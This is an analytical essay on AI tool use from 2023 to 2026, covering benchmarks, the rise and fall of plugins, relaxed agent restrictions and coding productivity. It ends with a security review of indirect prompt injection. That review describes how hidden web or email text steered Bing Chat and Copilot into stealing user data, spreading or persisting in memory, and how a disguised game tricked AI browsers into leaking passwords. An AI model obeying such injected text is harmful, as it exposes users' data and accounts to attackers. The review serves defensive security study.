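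HAL's records suggest that recovering from errors matters a great deal in practice. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, covering scientific programming and reproducing published research, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent eventually succeeded. Agents that corrected an error were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to complete the task. Agents that checked their results, for example by writing a test for their own code, were between 13% and 87% more likely to complete it. These are correlations, and may partly reflect that errors are easier to recover from in easier tasks. AutoGPT, by contrast, was known for repeating itself without detecting that it was stuck.

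Several things made models more reliable after 2023, and it's hard to divide the credit because developers changed them all at once.

Practice was probably one of the most important reasons models got better at using tools. WebGPT learned mainly by imitating people, so its training was limited by how many recordings people made. Developers increasingly turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This suits tool use because a program can often check whether the code ran or the answer was right. The model also practices recovering from its own mistakes, instead of only copying a person who made none. OpenAI trained Deep Research this way on difficult browsing tasks. Its BrowseComp score can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because Deep Research also used a stronger model than GPT-4o and its training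 included data aimed at questions of that kind. Still, a browser alone had added only 1.3 points to GPT-4o's score.

Better general models also helped. Davidson and colleagues noted that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and that larger models often benefit more from such techniques.

Scaffolds also became better at handling long tasks. When a model's context fills up, the software can summarise the earlier work and carry on. Anthropic's software did this in its BrowseComp tests, where a single question could use up to 10 million tokens (short pieces of text). Because summaries can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed, OpenAI added a feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work. The idea was as old as AutoGPT, but it became much more useful once models could use it well.

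### The same model with and without tools

The rising scores are therefore poor evidence about tools specifically, and benchmarks such as OSWorld have no meaningful score without tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a better source. It contains 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, hard even for specialists, and was designed to exclude questions that a quick web search would answer. Developers often publish two scores for the same model, one from reasoning alone and one with tools such as web search and code.

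| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 | 17% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% |

The scores for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic. The other scores come from R&D World's comparison, which took them from the developers' publications.

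Tools clearly help here, by about as much as one model upgrade. Opus 4.8 with tools scored slightly higher than its successor, Opus 5, without tools. But two or three upgrades help more than tools do. Mythos 5 without tools scored well above GPT-5.5 with tools.

Tools added 10.8 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 points for Mythos 5, the stronger model. I don't think these numbers show that the gain shrinks as models improve, though that would make sense if better models already knew more of what they would otherwise have looked up.

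A better model has fewer wrong answers left for tools to correct. Tools reduced the number of wrong answers by 16% to 19% for every model except Mythos 5, with no downward trend.

Second, differences in the test setup are large enough to produce the apparent trend. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, yet tools added 7.4 points to one and 5.5 to the other. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass some questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, which probably explains some of the difference. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, found that this happened in about 8% of its tasks, mostly on scientific questions from tests that included Humanity's Last Exam. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, since each chooses its own tools, limits and grading. OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 63.6% with tools, about a point below Anthropic's own figure.

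Leaked answers could inflate the scores with tools and make the gain from tools look larger than it is. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had found it in a leaked source. This should remove most of the problem for the Claude models, although Anthropic can only block the sites it knows about.

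The benefit also depends heavily on the task. Anthropic published similar pairs of scores for three tests that involve images or documents. In Chartography, models read values from specialised charts. In BenchCAD, they write code that reproduces a three-dimensional part from pictures of it, and the score reflects how much the two shapes overlap. In GDP.pdf, they answer professional questions about long documents. The scores are out of 100, without and then with tools:

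| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 17.0 → 75.0 | 36.0 → 85.2 | 29.6 → 83.0 |
| BenchCAD | 27.7 → 52.1 | 37.8 → 67.8 | 36.6 → 82.1 |
| GDP.pdf | 77.5 → 84.8 | 81.8 → 87.3 | 83.4 → 85.5 |

Tools took models from failing most chart questions to answering most of them correctly, and added a few points on documents. On ArxivMath, a test of research-level mathematics, they added half a point to Opus 5's score of 90.8%. Tools help most when they supply something the model lacks, such as a way to enlarge part of an image, and least when the model can already do the task by reading and thinking.

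The largest gains came from giving models a place to run code and a program for cropping images. These tools are much closer to the code interpreter of 2023 than to the browser or the third-party plugins, which got most of the attention at the time. On both Chartography and BenchCAD, Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored much higher with tools at the same or lower cost, so the improvement doesn't come simply from letting the model work for longer.

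The claim that tools greatly raise capability holds for some kinds of work but not others. It was much less true in 2023 than its supporters expected, and tool use mostly worked badly for the first two years. Aschenbrenner's idea of "unhobbling" is closer to what happened, but it suggests that models already had the ability and only needed an obstacle removed. GPT-4 had a browser and a code interpreter but mostly lacked the skill to use them over many steps.

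BenchCAD shows how separate that skill can be from the rest of a model's ability. The benefit from tools grew from 24 points for Opus 4.8 to 30 for Mythos 5 and 45 for Opus 5, whereas on Humanity's Last Exam it seemed to shrink. Anthropic attributes much of this to models being able to produce a shape, look at it and correct the code. Mythos 5 was slightly better than Opus 5 without tools, but Opus 5 was better by 14 points when both had the same tools.

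## Did people use plugins, and how long did the launch restrictions last?

OpenAI predicted that language models would have a much larger economic effect with tools than without them, relying on a paper that its own researchers had helped to write, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimated how much American work language models could speed up, using a database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, such as cashing cheques or monitoring a computer system. It called a task "exposed" if a model could at least halve the time it took without making the result worse. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately, and both sets of ratings put the share exposed by a model alone at about 15%. With software built around the model, the share rose to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's.

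These numbers are estimates of what might be technically possible. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict when anyone would adopt the tools. Much of the software didn't exist yet, so raters had to judge whether developers could build something useful for each task, which could be a plugin, an image generator, or a research program for lawyers. The raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, not people who did the jobs.

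The comparison between 15% and roughly half has a less obvious weakness. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 82% of the time about whether a task was exposed at all, when chance would produce about 50% agreement. They agreed 81% of the time about whether a model could do it without extra software, but chance would produce about 75%, because both answered "no" for most tasks. They were fairly consistent about which tasks AI could speed up, but much less so about which tasks needed added software, and OpenAI's prediction depended on the second distinction.

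### Plugins lasted about a year

OpenAI began offering browsing and plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 12 May 2023, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Analytics Drift's *OpenAI Rolling Out ChatGPT Plugins to Plus Users* reports that subscribers could choose from more than 70 third-party plugins.

Within a month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said that plugins other than browsing lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them in their current form. The original account is no longer online. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reports that the company Humanloop published it and that OpenAI asked for its removal. The remark survives in other people's writing, including Rickard's *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* and a June 2023 post by Simon Willison that links to it. Gizmodo quotes the remark,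 but in words almost identical to Rickard's headline, so the gist is more reliable than the wording.

OpenAI switched off browsing on 3 July 2023 because users who asked for the full text of a web page sometimes got it. People had used this to read paywalled articles, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT pulls plug on Bing integration*. Some subscribers complained that browsing was the only reason they paid for ChatGPT. OpenAI restored browsing twelve weeks later, on 27 September.

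The plugin store eventually held a little more than 1,000 plugins by OpenAI's count, although Gizmodo reported "thousands". Ben Thompson was right that many more plugins would follow the first dozen. But the number of plugins doesn't show how much people used them, and OpenAI was already working on a replacement. In November 2023 it introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that people could make without writing code, and removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen. Just before Christmas it asked plugin developers to turn their work into GPTs, and some objected that plugins could do more than GPTs.

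The GPT Store opened on 10 January 2024. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. OpenAI explained the decision by citing the adoption of GPTs, of which there were already hundreds of thousands. That number isn't comparable with 1,000 plugins, because a GPT could be little more than saved instructions, while every plugin connected ChatGPT to a working service.

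### Why most plugins failed

One of several explanations Rickard suggested for low plugin use was that GPT-4 chose the wrong plugin or failed when it had to use several in sequence. The GAIA results support this, since GPT-4 failed about six questions in seven even when researchers chose its plugins. But unreliability explains why complicated jobs went badly better than it explains why people didn't use plugins for simple things, such as finding a table at a restaurant.

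Rickard thought that chat was the wrong interface for those. People who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, and it is hard to steer a chatbot without knowing what you want. Altman reportedly made a related point, that companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT when they really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Eloundou and colleagues had also reported that their raters tended to get stuck on tasks that existing technology already handled reasonably well, such as making reservations. Three of the launch partners, Expedia, Kayak and OpenTable, already had websites for making reservations.

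Rickard also listed more mundane obstacles. Users had to pick their plugins in advance and could send GPT-4 only 25 messages every three hours, and perhaps nobody had yet built a plugin that people badly wanted.

Browsing and the code interpreter survived, which helps narrow down these explanations. Both ran in the same chat window as the plugins and on the same kind of model, yet Willison used both every day and hadn't found an outside plugin worth keeping. So neither chat nor the message limit can be the whole problem. Browsing and running code gave ChatGPT new abilities, whereas a typical outside plugin gave users another way to reach a service they could already use. The main cause therefore seems to be that outside plugins lacked uses, with unreliability close behind. One person's habits are weak evidence, but Altman's exception for browsing supports the same conclusion.

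The complaint about chat has held up in one respect, in that OpenAI has been adding buttons to ChatGPT. In August 2026 it brought back restaurant bookings with OpenTable and two other services, and this time the reply shows the available tables as times to select. In October it added calculators, comparisons and other interactive elements to ordinary replies. These additions run against Adept's 2022 prediction that menus and buttons would soon look as dated as landline phones.

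### The idea came back under other names

OpenAI had also predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI, and they did within about two years. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared format for offering tools to language models. A company runs a program called an MCP server, which lists tools with a description of each and the information it needs. Any AI application that supports the protocol can read the list and call the tools. Plugin calls in 2023 worked the same way, but with MCP the developer no longer has to build a separate connection for every chatbot.

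OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026). Timms co-founded a company that sells shared email inboxes, and its single MCP server offers the same 47 tools to ChatGPT and Claude. Timms therefore has an interest in praising the standard, but OpenAI's own requirements confirm its importance. *ChatGPT transforms into a platform with new directory* (2025) describes the app directory that OpenAI opened in December 2025, and CMOtech reports that developers had to supply MCP details with every app they submitted. OpenAI was right about open standards, although the one that spread came from a competitor, not from the early attempt OpenAI was working on in 2023. OpenAI has since introduced its own open format, Agent Plugins, which 9to5Mac describes as a way to package MCP servers with written instructions.

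OpenAI also brought back the word "plugin". It announced in its release notes for 9 July 2026 that a Plugin Directory was replacing the App Directory. Its programming agent, Codex, already had plugins by then, as the June entries in the *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes show. Developers who had built an app didn't have to change it, because a plugin "simply wraps it", according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge OpenAI combines apps and plugins*.

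OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT now uses any installed plugin when it seems relevant. People therefore don't have to choose one for each conversation, which was one of Rickard's complaints. GPTs had replaced the original plugins, but the same page reports that some business customers lost the ability to create new GPTs on 26 October 2026 and can move their existing ones into plugins.

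People took longer to find uses for agents that operate a web browser. OpenAI released Operator, which could click and type on websites, in January 2025, and Deep Research, which mainly reads and summarises, soon afterwards. OpenAI merged the two that July, and its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), explained that many of the requests people made to Operator were better suited to Deep Research. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary from that month, found the combined product a substantial upgrade but added, "we still don't see much to do with it".

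On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that each have their own computer in the cloud and keep working when the user isn't there. At first it offered them only on its more expensive plans. OpenAI's release notes give no user numbers, so it isn't clear whether dots have attracted more regular use than the 2023 plugins did.

### How long each limit lasted

As OpenAI moved from plugins to agents, it relaxed all the main restrictions it had announced in March 2023, but at very different speeds.

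| Limit in March 2023 | When OpenAI relaxed it | Product | Main safeguards in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The browser only reads pages | January 2025, after 22 months | Operator | The user enters passwords and payment details; a second model watches for suspicious behaviour |
| The browser cannot submit forms | January 2025 for US customers on the Pro plan; July 2025 for other paying customers | Operator, then ChatGPT agent | The model asks before placing an order or sending an email |
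| Code cannot reach the internet | June 2025, after 26 months | Codex | Access is off by default; the user chooses which sites to allow |
| The model acts only when a user explicitly asks | July 2025 for repeating tasks; September 2026 for continuous work | ChatGPT agent, then dots | The user sets the goal and decides what the agent may do alone |

These dates apply only to OpenAI's own products. AutoGPT users were free of most of the limits within a week of the plugin announcement, and three months before Operator was released, Anthropic offered developers a model that could operate a computer.

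In 2023 OpenAI ruled out form submission because it created more opportunities for security and safety problems. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) justifies allowing it by the model's usefulness, since a model that can work a mouse and keyboard can use any website without a special connection. It doesn't argue that the earlier problems had gone away. OpenAI first released Operator to a small group of customers to learn from them. It trained Operator to refuse bank transactions and other high-stakes tasks, and required users to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email.

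The July 2025 release kept most of these precautions and extended web actions to far more people. OpenAI acknowledged that the new agent's overall risk was higher than Operator's. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't use the agent to steal stored information, and restricted the programs the agent ran to downloading images and certain datasets.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of the remaining safeguards. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, including 100% of those that involved completing a financial transaction. OpenAI thinks the true overall rate was higher because the test wrongly counted some successes as failures. But the agent refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for the later version of Operator.

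At first, a browser that could not submit forms had protected users, but they now relied much more on the model stopping to ask at the right moment.

Since then, users have gained some control over the confirmation step. Timms lists four settings for connected apps, from "always ask" to "never ask". OpenAI's help page on plugins now even includes instructions for trades through the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that seem to be stuck.

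The limit on code has lasted longer than the table suggests. Codex launched on 16 May 2025 in a sealed environment (OpenAI, *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card*, 2025). Eighteen days later, an update to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced that users could give it internet access. There were strong practical reasons for this, such as installing other people's code and running tests that need outside resources (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Users could restrict Codex to approved sites and to requests that only fetch information. The settings page, which Willison reproduced, carried a warning that access could still lead to stolen code or passwords.

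OpenAI loosened the restrictions on ChatGPT's ordinary code sandbox much less. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that programs in the sandbox still couldn't contact the internet directly, almost three years after the original restriction. They could install code packages through an intermediary run by OpenAI, and ChatGPT could download a file if its address had already come up in the conversation. When Willison tried to make ChatGPT visit a newly assembled address, which could have carried private data out, the download tool blocked the request. OpenAI had made it easier to bring information into the sandbox while still restricting what could leave. It hadn't announced any of this in its release notes, so anyone tracking the limits through official announcements would have missed it.

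The rule that the model acts only on request weakened more gradually. In July 2025, a user could ask ChatGPT agent to prepare the same report every Monday. A year later, a new agent called ChatGPT Work could start a task when something changed in a connected app. Dots go further. They keep working towards a goal between conversations and, since late October 2026, can text their owners unprompted. A user still sets the goal, but a single request can now authorise weeks of actions that the user never specifically asked for. For GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, OpenAI added monitoring that can pause a conversation if the agent may have misunderstood its instructions, according to the Hungarian edition of its release notes, *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*.

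### More code, but not much more software

Programming is one of the best tests of the economic prediction, because programmers adopted AI tools early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone.

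So many developers now use AI that it is hard to find a fair comparison group, so Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The two groups followed similar trends before the adoption date, which makes it less likely that the adopters were about to have a busy year anyway. The table shows the estimated combined effect of all three generations.

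| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means neither can easily replace the other.

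A simplified version of their model, with a single stage of production, shows how restrictive that is. Let X be the amount of AI-assisted code, H the amount of human review, and Y the finished output. If both inputs carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. With review unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold or without limit raises output by 26%. After the first doubling, writing code faster adds little unless review also gets faster.

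The study also provides a rough version of OpenAI's comparison between models with and without tools. Autocomplete only suggests text, much like a plain model, and it raised releases by 10%. Agents that could edit files raised releases by a further 20%. The direction matches the prediction, but the agents also ran on newer and better models, so their ability to act doesn't explain all of the further increase.

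It's less clear that anyone outside the industry has benefited yet. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and it's not possible to tell which from the data. The study also excludes software that companies build for their own use, where gains could be larger.

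## Did text on web pages take control of models?

By late 2025, ChatGPT could submit forms, place orders and send email for its users, so it mattered whose instructions it followed. The most detailed early warning came in February 2023, before ChatGPT could do any of those things. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and argued that attackers could control a model through the text it reads.

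The early predictions relied on an analogy with ordinary computer security. A language model behaves somewhat like a computer whose programs are in plain language, so letting it read a stranger's web page is a little like running a stranger's program. An attacker only needs a way to put text where the victim's model will read it, such as a web page, an email, an image or software documentation, and doesn't need access to the model or the victim's account. On a web page, the text can be in a part of the code that browsers never display. Even a model that can only fetch pages is useful to an attacker, because the addresses it requests can carry private information out.

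Greshake and colleagues went through the known types of cyberattack and worked out how each might apply to a model. They demonstrated most of them, but in quite different places:

| Attack | Where they demonstrated it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing information | Bing Chat and a test application | The chatbot coaxed out the user's name and offered a link that contained it |
| Fraud and malware | Bing Chat | The chatbot announced that the user had won a gift card and had to verify an account |
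| Manipulated answers | Bing Chat | The chatbot gave wrong summaries, avoided a named newspaper and denied that Einstein won a Nobel Prize |
| Disabling the service | Bing Chat | The chatbot timed out or ran useless searches |
| Spreading between systems | Test application | The model emailed the injection to everyone in the address book |
| Remote control | Test application | The model fetched new orders from a mock attacker's server |
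| Persistence | Test application | The model saved the injection in its memory and obeyed it again in a later session |
| Altered code suggestions | GitHub Copilot | The attack worked in small examples and much less well in larger programs |

The researchers had built their own test application before Microsoft launched Bing Chat. It had a mock inbox, address book, memory and search engine, and couldn't reach any real system. To test Bing Chat, they opened pages stored on their own computers in Microsoft's Edge browser, which had a feature that let the chatbot read whatever page was open. This protected other users but didn't test whether a search engine would find an attacker's page. The tests on a real product therefore provided good evidence for the predictions about fraud and misinformation. The evidence for the more alarming predictions, about attacks that spread, persist or give an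 attacker continuing control, came from software the researchers had designed.

The researchers didn't measure success rates, because too much depended on how each conversation went. They reported that attacks often worked on the first draft, and left their spelling mistakes in to show this. In one session, the hidden text told Bing Chat little more than to get the user's name without raising suspicion. After answering a question about the weather, Bing Chat asked what the user was doing tomorrow, then what their job was. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Bing Chat also followed instructions in a web page that would have made it end the conversation if the user had typed them.

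Greshake and colleagues expected defences to be difficult, partly because using a second model to check pages for instructions posed a dilemma. A simple model would be harder to hijack but might miss a disguised instruction, while a model capable enough to understand the disguise might follow the instruction. They thought the attacks were practical with existing technology and "might cause immediate harm". Their prediction that models would be easy to hijack and hard to protect turned out very differently from their prediction that attackers would take advantage.

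### Flaws in products that people used

Researchers soon found weaknesses in real products, though not all of them support the first prediction. In 2023, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner studied ChatGPT's plugins and found some that illustrated several possible attacks between plugins, users and OpenAI's platform. In March 2024, the security company Salt Security disclosed flaws in ChatGPT's plugin system and in some individual plugins, one of which could have given an attacker access to a user's private code on GitHub. Those flaws were in the process for installing plugins and logging in, and an attacker could have used them without injecting any text. They show the danger of connecting a chatbot to many outside services, but they aren't evidence of whether text can hijack a model.

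EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is a much closer match. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An attacker would send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image, sending the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected. Greshake and colleagues had named this product in 2023 as one they wanted to test but couldn't access.

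AI browsers, which have an agent built in, gave attackers more to exploit. A conventional browser keeps websites apart, so that code on one page can't read the user's email in another tab. An agent that can read both pages and act on either can carry information between them. It may also be working in accounts where the user is already logged in. Anthropic says its own browser agent can go to new addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which are useful to an attacker who gains influence over it. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers in 2026 and found that four were exposed to attacks across sites.

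The security company LayerX had an even higher success rate that June. It disguised a request for sensitive data as part of a game with made-up rules. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data, and that most of the companies had not fixed the problem by the end of the month. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet among the affected browsers. The trick is similar to the imaginary scenarios that people used to get around ChatGPT's rules in 2022.

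In July, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, each in a different way. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traces all four attacks to the same underlying flaw. One team attacked Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Another attack poisoned an agent's memory, much as Greshake and colleagues had done in their test application.

More than three years after the first demonstrations, researchers could still hijack well-known products. We can't tell from these cases how often an attack would work, because a researcher who tries fifty attacks will usually publish the one that succeeded.

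### What attack success rates measure

Developers have begun to publish figures on prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, the risk had gone unquantified for years before Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke down results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic published similar results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 that July.

Anthropic has two main safeguards outside the model. Probes check the result of a tool call for text that resembles an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A separate classifier examines the model's tool calls before they run and blocks the dangerous ones. Some products combine the two in what Anthropic calls auto mode. If each safeguard missed 5% of attacks and the misses were independent, 0.25% of attacks would get past both.

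The classifier also at least partly avoids the dilemma that Greshake and colleagues described. It doesn't need to detect a disguised instruction if it can detect that sending a password to an unknown website is unsafe. It would help much less against a false summary, since a model can mislead its user without making a dangerous tool call.

The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

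| Setting and attempts per scenario | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no added safeguards | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | 50% | 57% |
| | Opus 5 | 0.5% | 7% | 7% |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | Not needed |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.0% | 58% | 38% |
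| | Opus 5 | 0.6% | 33% | 10% |
| Web browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 63% | 0.8% |
| | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 9% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting. The safeguards are probes in the computer use and coding tests, and auto mode in the browser tests. The Opus 4.6 results come from an earlier round of testing, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest.

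Opus 5 was far harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. The safeguards made a large difference in the browser but very little in computer use. Anthropic tested the two newer models on only 14 computer-use scenarios, so the apparent increase for Opus 4.8 from 50% to 57% is a difference of one scenario.

Success rates climb with repeated attempts for a simple reason. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

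1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A defence that stops 95% of attempts therefore has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. In practice, the risk rises more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got through to that model 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten got through 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 got through 63% of the time. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower because attempts aren't independent. Some scenarios are easy for the attacker and others resist almost everything, so if 99 attempts at a scenario have failed, the hundredth will probably fail too.

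The Opus 5 browser result is uneven in the same way. Anthropic made 1,290 attempts, of which 3.7%, or about 48, succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Within those 11, the attacks worked about 43% of the time. A user's risk therefore depends much less on the average than on whether they come across one of the pages that work. An attacker who finds such a page can show it to any number of people, since the same page can hijack every agent that reads it.

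With auto mode on, none of the attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. This very good result meets part of the standard for counting the prediction wrong, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios would be consistent with no failures at the 95% confidence level. The sample wasn't random, because professional testers wrote the attacks. That should make them harder than average, but a real attacker can keep working on a new approach long after a test ends. The Decoder also notes that the result applies only to products with auto mode switched on.

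### Why fixed sets of attacks mislead

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks overstates its security because it measures resistance to attacks that have already been tried. Scores improve as developers learn from known attacks, even if they don't train on the exact test. A real attacker can see which attacks fail and change them. Anthropic has stopped using one public benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum, and it now tests with attackers that adapt.

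The coding results suggest how large the difference can be. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards. In July, attacks succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios, and in 38 of 40 when it wasn't using extended thinking. A stronger attacker is at least as likely an explanation as Opus 4.8 being weaker in some respects. Anthropic's July test used Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human ideas to improve its attacks.

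Gray Swan developed Shade's coding attacks against earlier models and then used them on the new ones. If Opus 4.8 was among those earlier models, the test was unfairly hard on it and made Opus 5's improvement look too large. But much of the improvement is probably real, because the attack success rate still fell from 7.1% to 0.5% in the computer-use test, where the attacker practised directly on the test scenarios.

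Comparisons between companies need similar care. Gray Swan built another benchmark with government institutes in Britain and the United States and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the organisers chose from a public competition because they worked on many models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Chance of success within 15 attempts |
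|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Because the set of attacks is fixed, these numbers are more useful for ranking models than for estimating risk. Anthropic produced the ranking and had an obvious interest in the result. But it tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have included some, so any advantage from this difference went to its competitors.

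A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.9% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. So the problem is unlikely to disappear just because models become more capable in other ways.

Published attack success rates can also differ widely for the same model. In Gray Swan's test, at least one of 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 63% of the time. In Anthropic's browser test, which also made 100 attempts per scenario, the rate was 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. The two tests used different attacks, and Anthropic measured the percentage of individual attacks that worked, not the chance that any of them did. Opus 4.5 could therefore resist 98.6% of attacks and still usually fail against a persistent attacker.

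Most of these tests unrealistically let the attacker practise on the exact scenario and try again without consequences. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The tests also mainly cover harmful actions, such as leaking or destroying data and making payments. They provide much less evidence about manipulated answers, which Bing Chat readily produced in 2023.

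The newest releases have continued to improve at resisting injected instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Its system card reports similar or better results on every injection test, but also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work, followed in October, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) covers its progress. Companies often use cheap models to process large numbers of pages, so gains in these models may matter more than another small gain in the most capable ones.

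Nobody has a complete solution, though. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The prediction that defences would be difficult has held up well, but Greshake and colleagues didn't foresee how much several imperfect defences could achieve together.

### Thousands of injections, but few thieves

Tests can't show whether anyone is using these attacks. To find out, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive of the web from October 2025. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as those telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and checked the matches to exclude pages such as tutorials and news articles.

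The archive contained 12,075 confirmed injections, on 9,676 pages. Two other services, which scan the internet for connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. About one page in every 124,000 was affected. The injections in the archive were concentrated on 285 of nearly 25 million websites.

Unexpectedly, website owners had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job advertisements and product listings, and about 1% were in comments and similar posts. The owners mainly wanted to interfere with the automated programs that collect their content. The most common injection was meant to make a model return a string of random numbers.

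| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading an AI system | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Some injections fit more than one category, and another 2,632 had no clear purpose. Of the 13 aimed at theft, nine were meant only to make the model reveal its own hidden instructions. Another 48 were meant to promote a job candidate, as in David C's example of the doctored CV.

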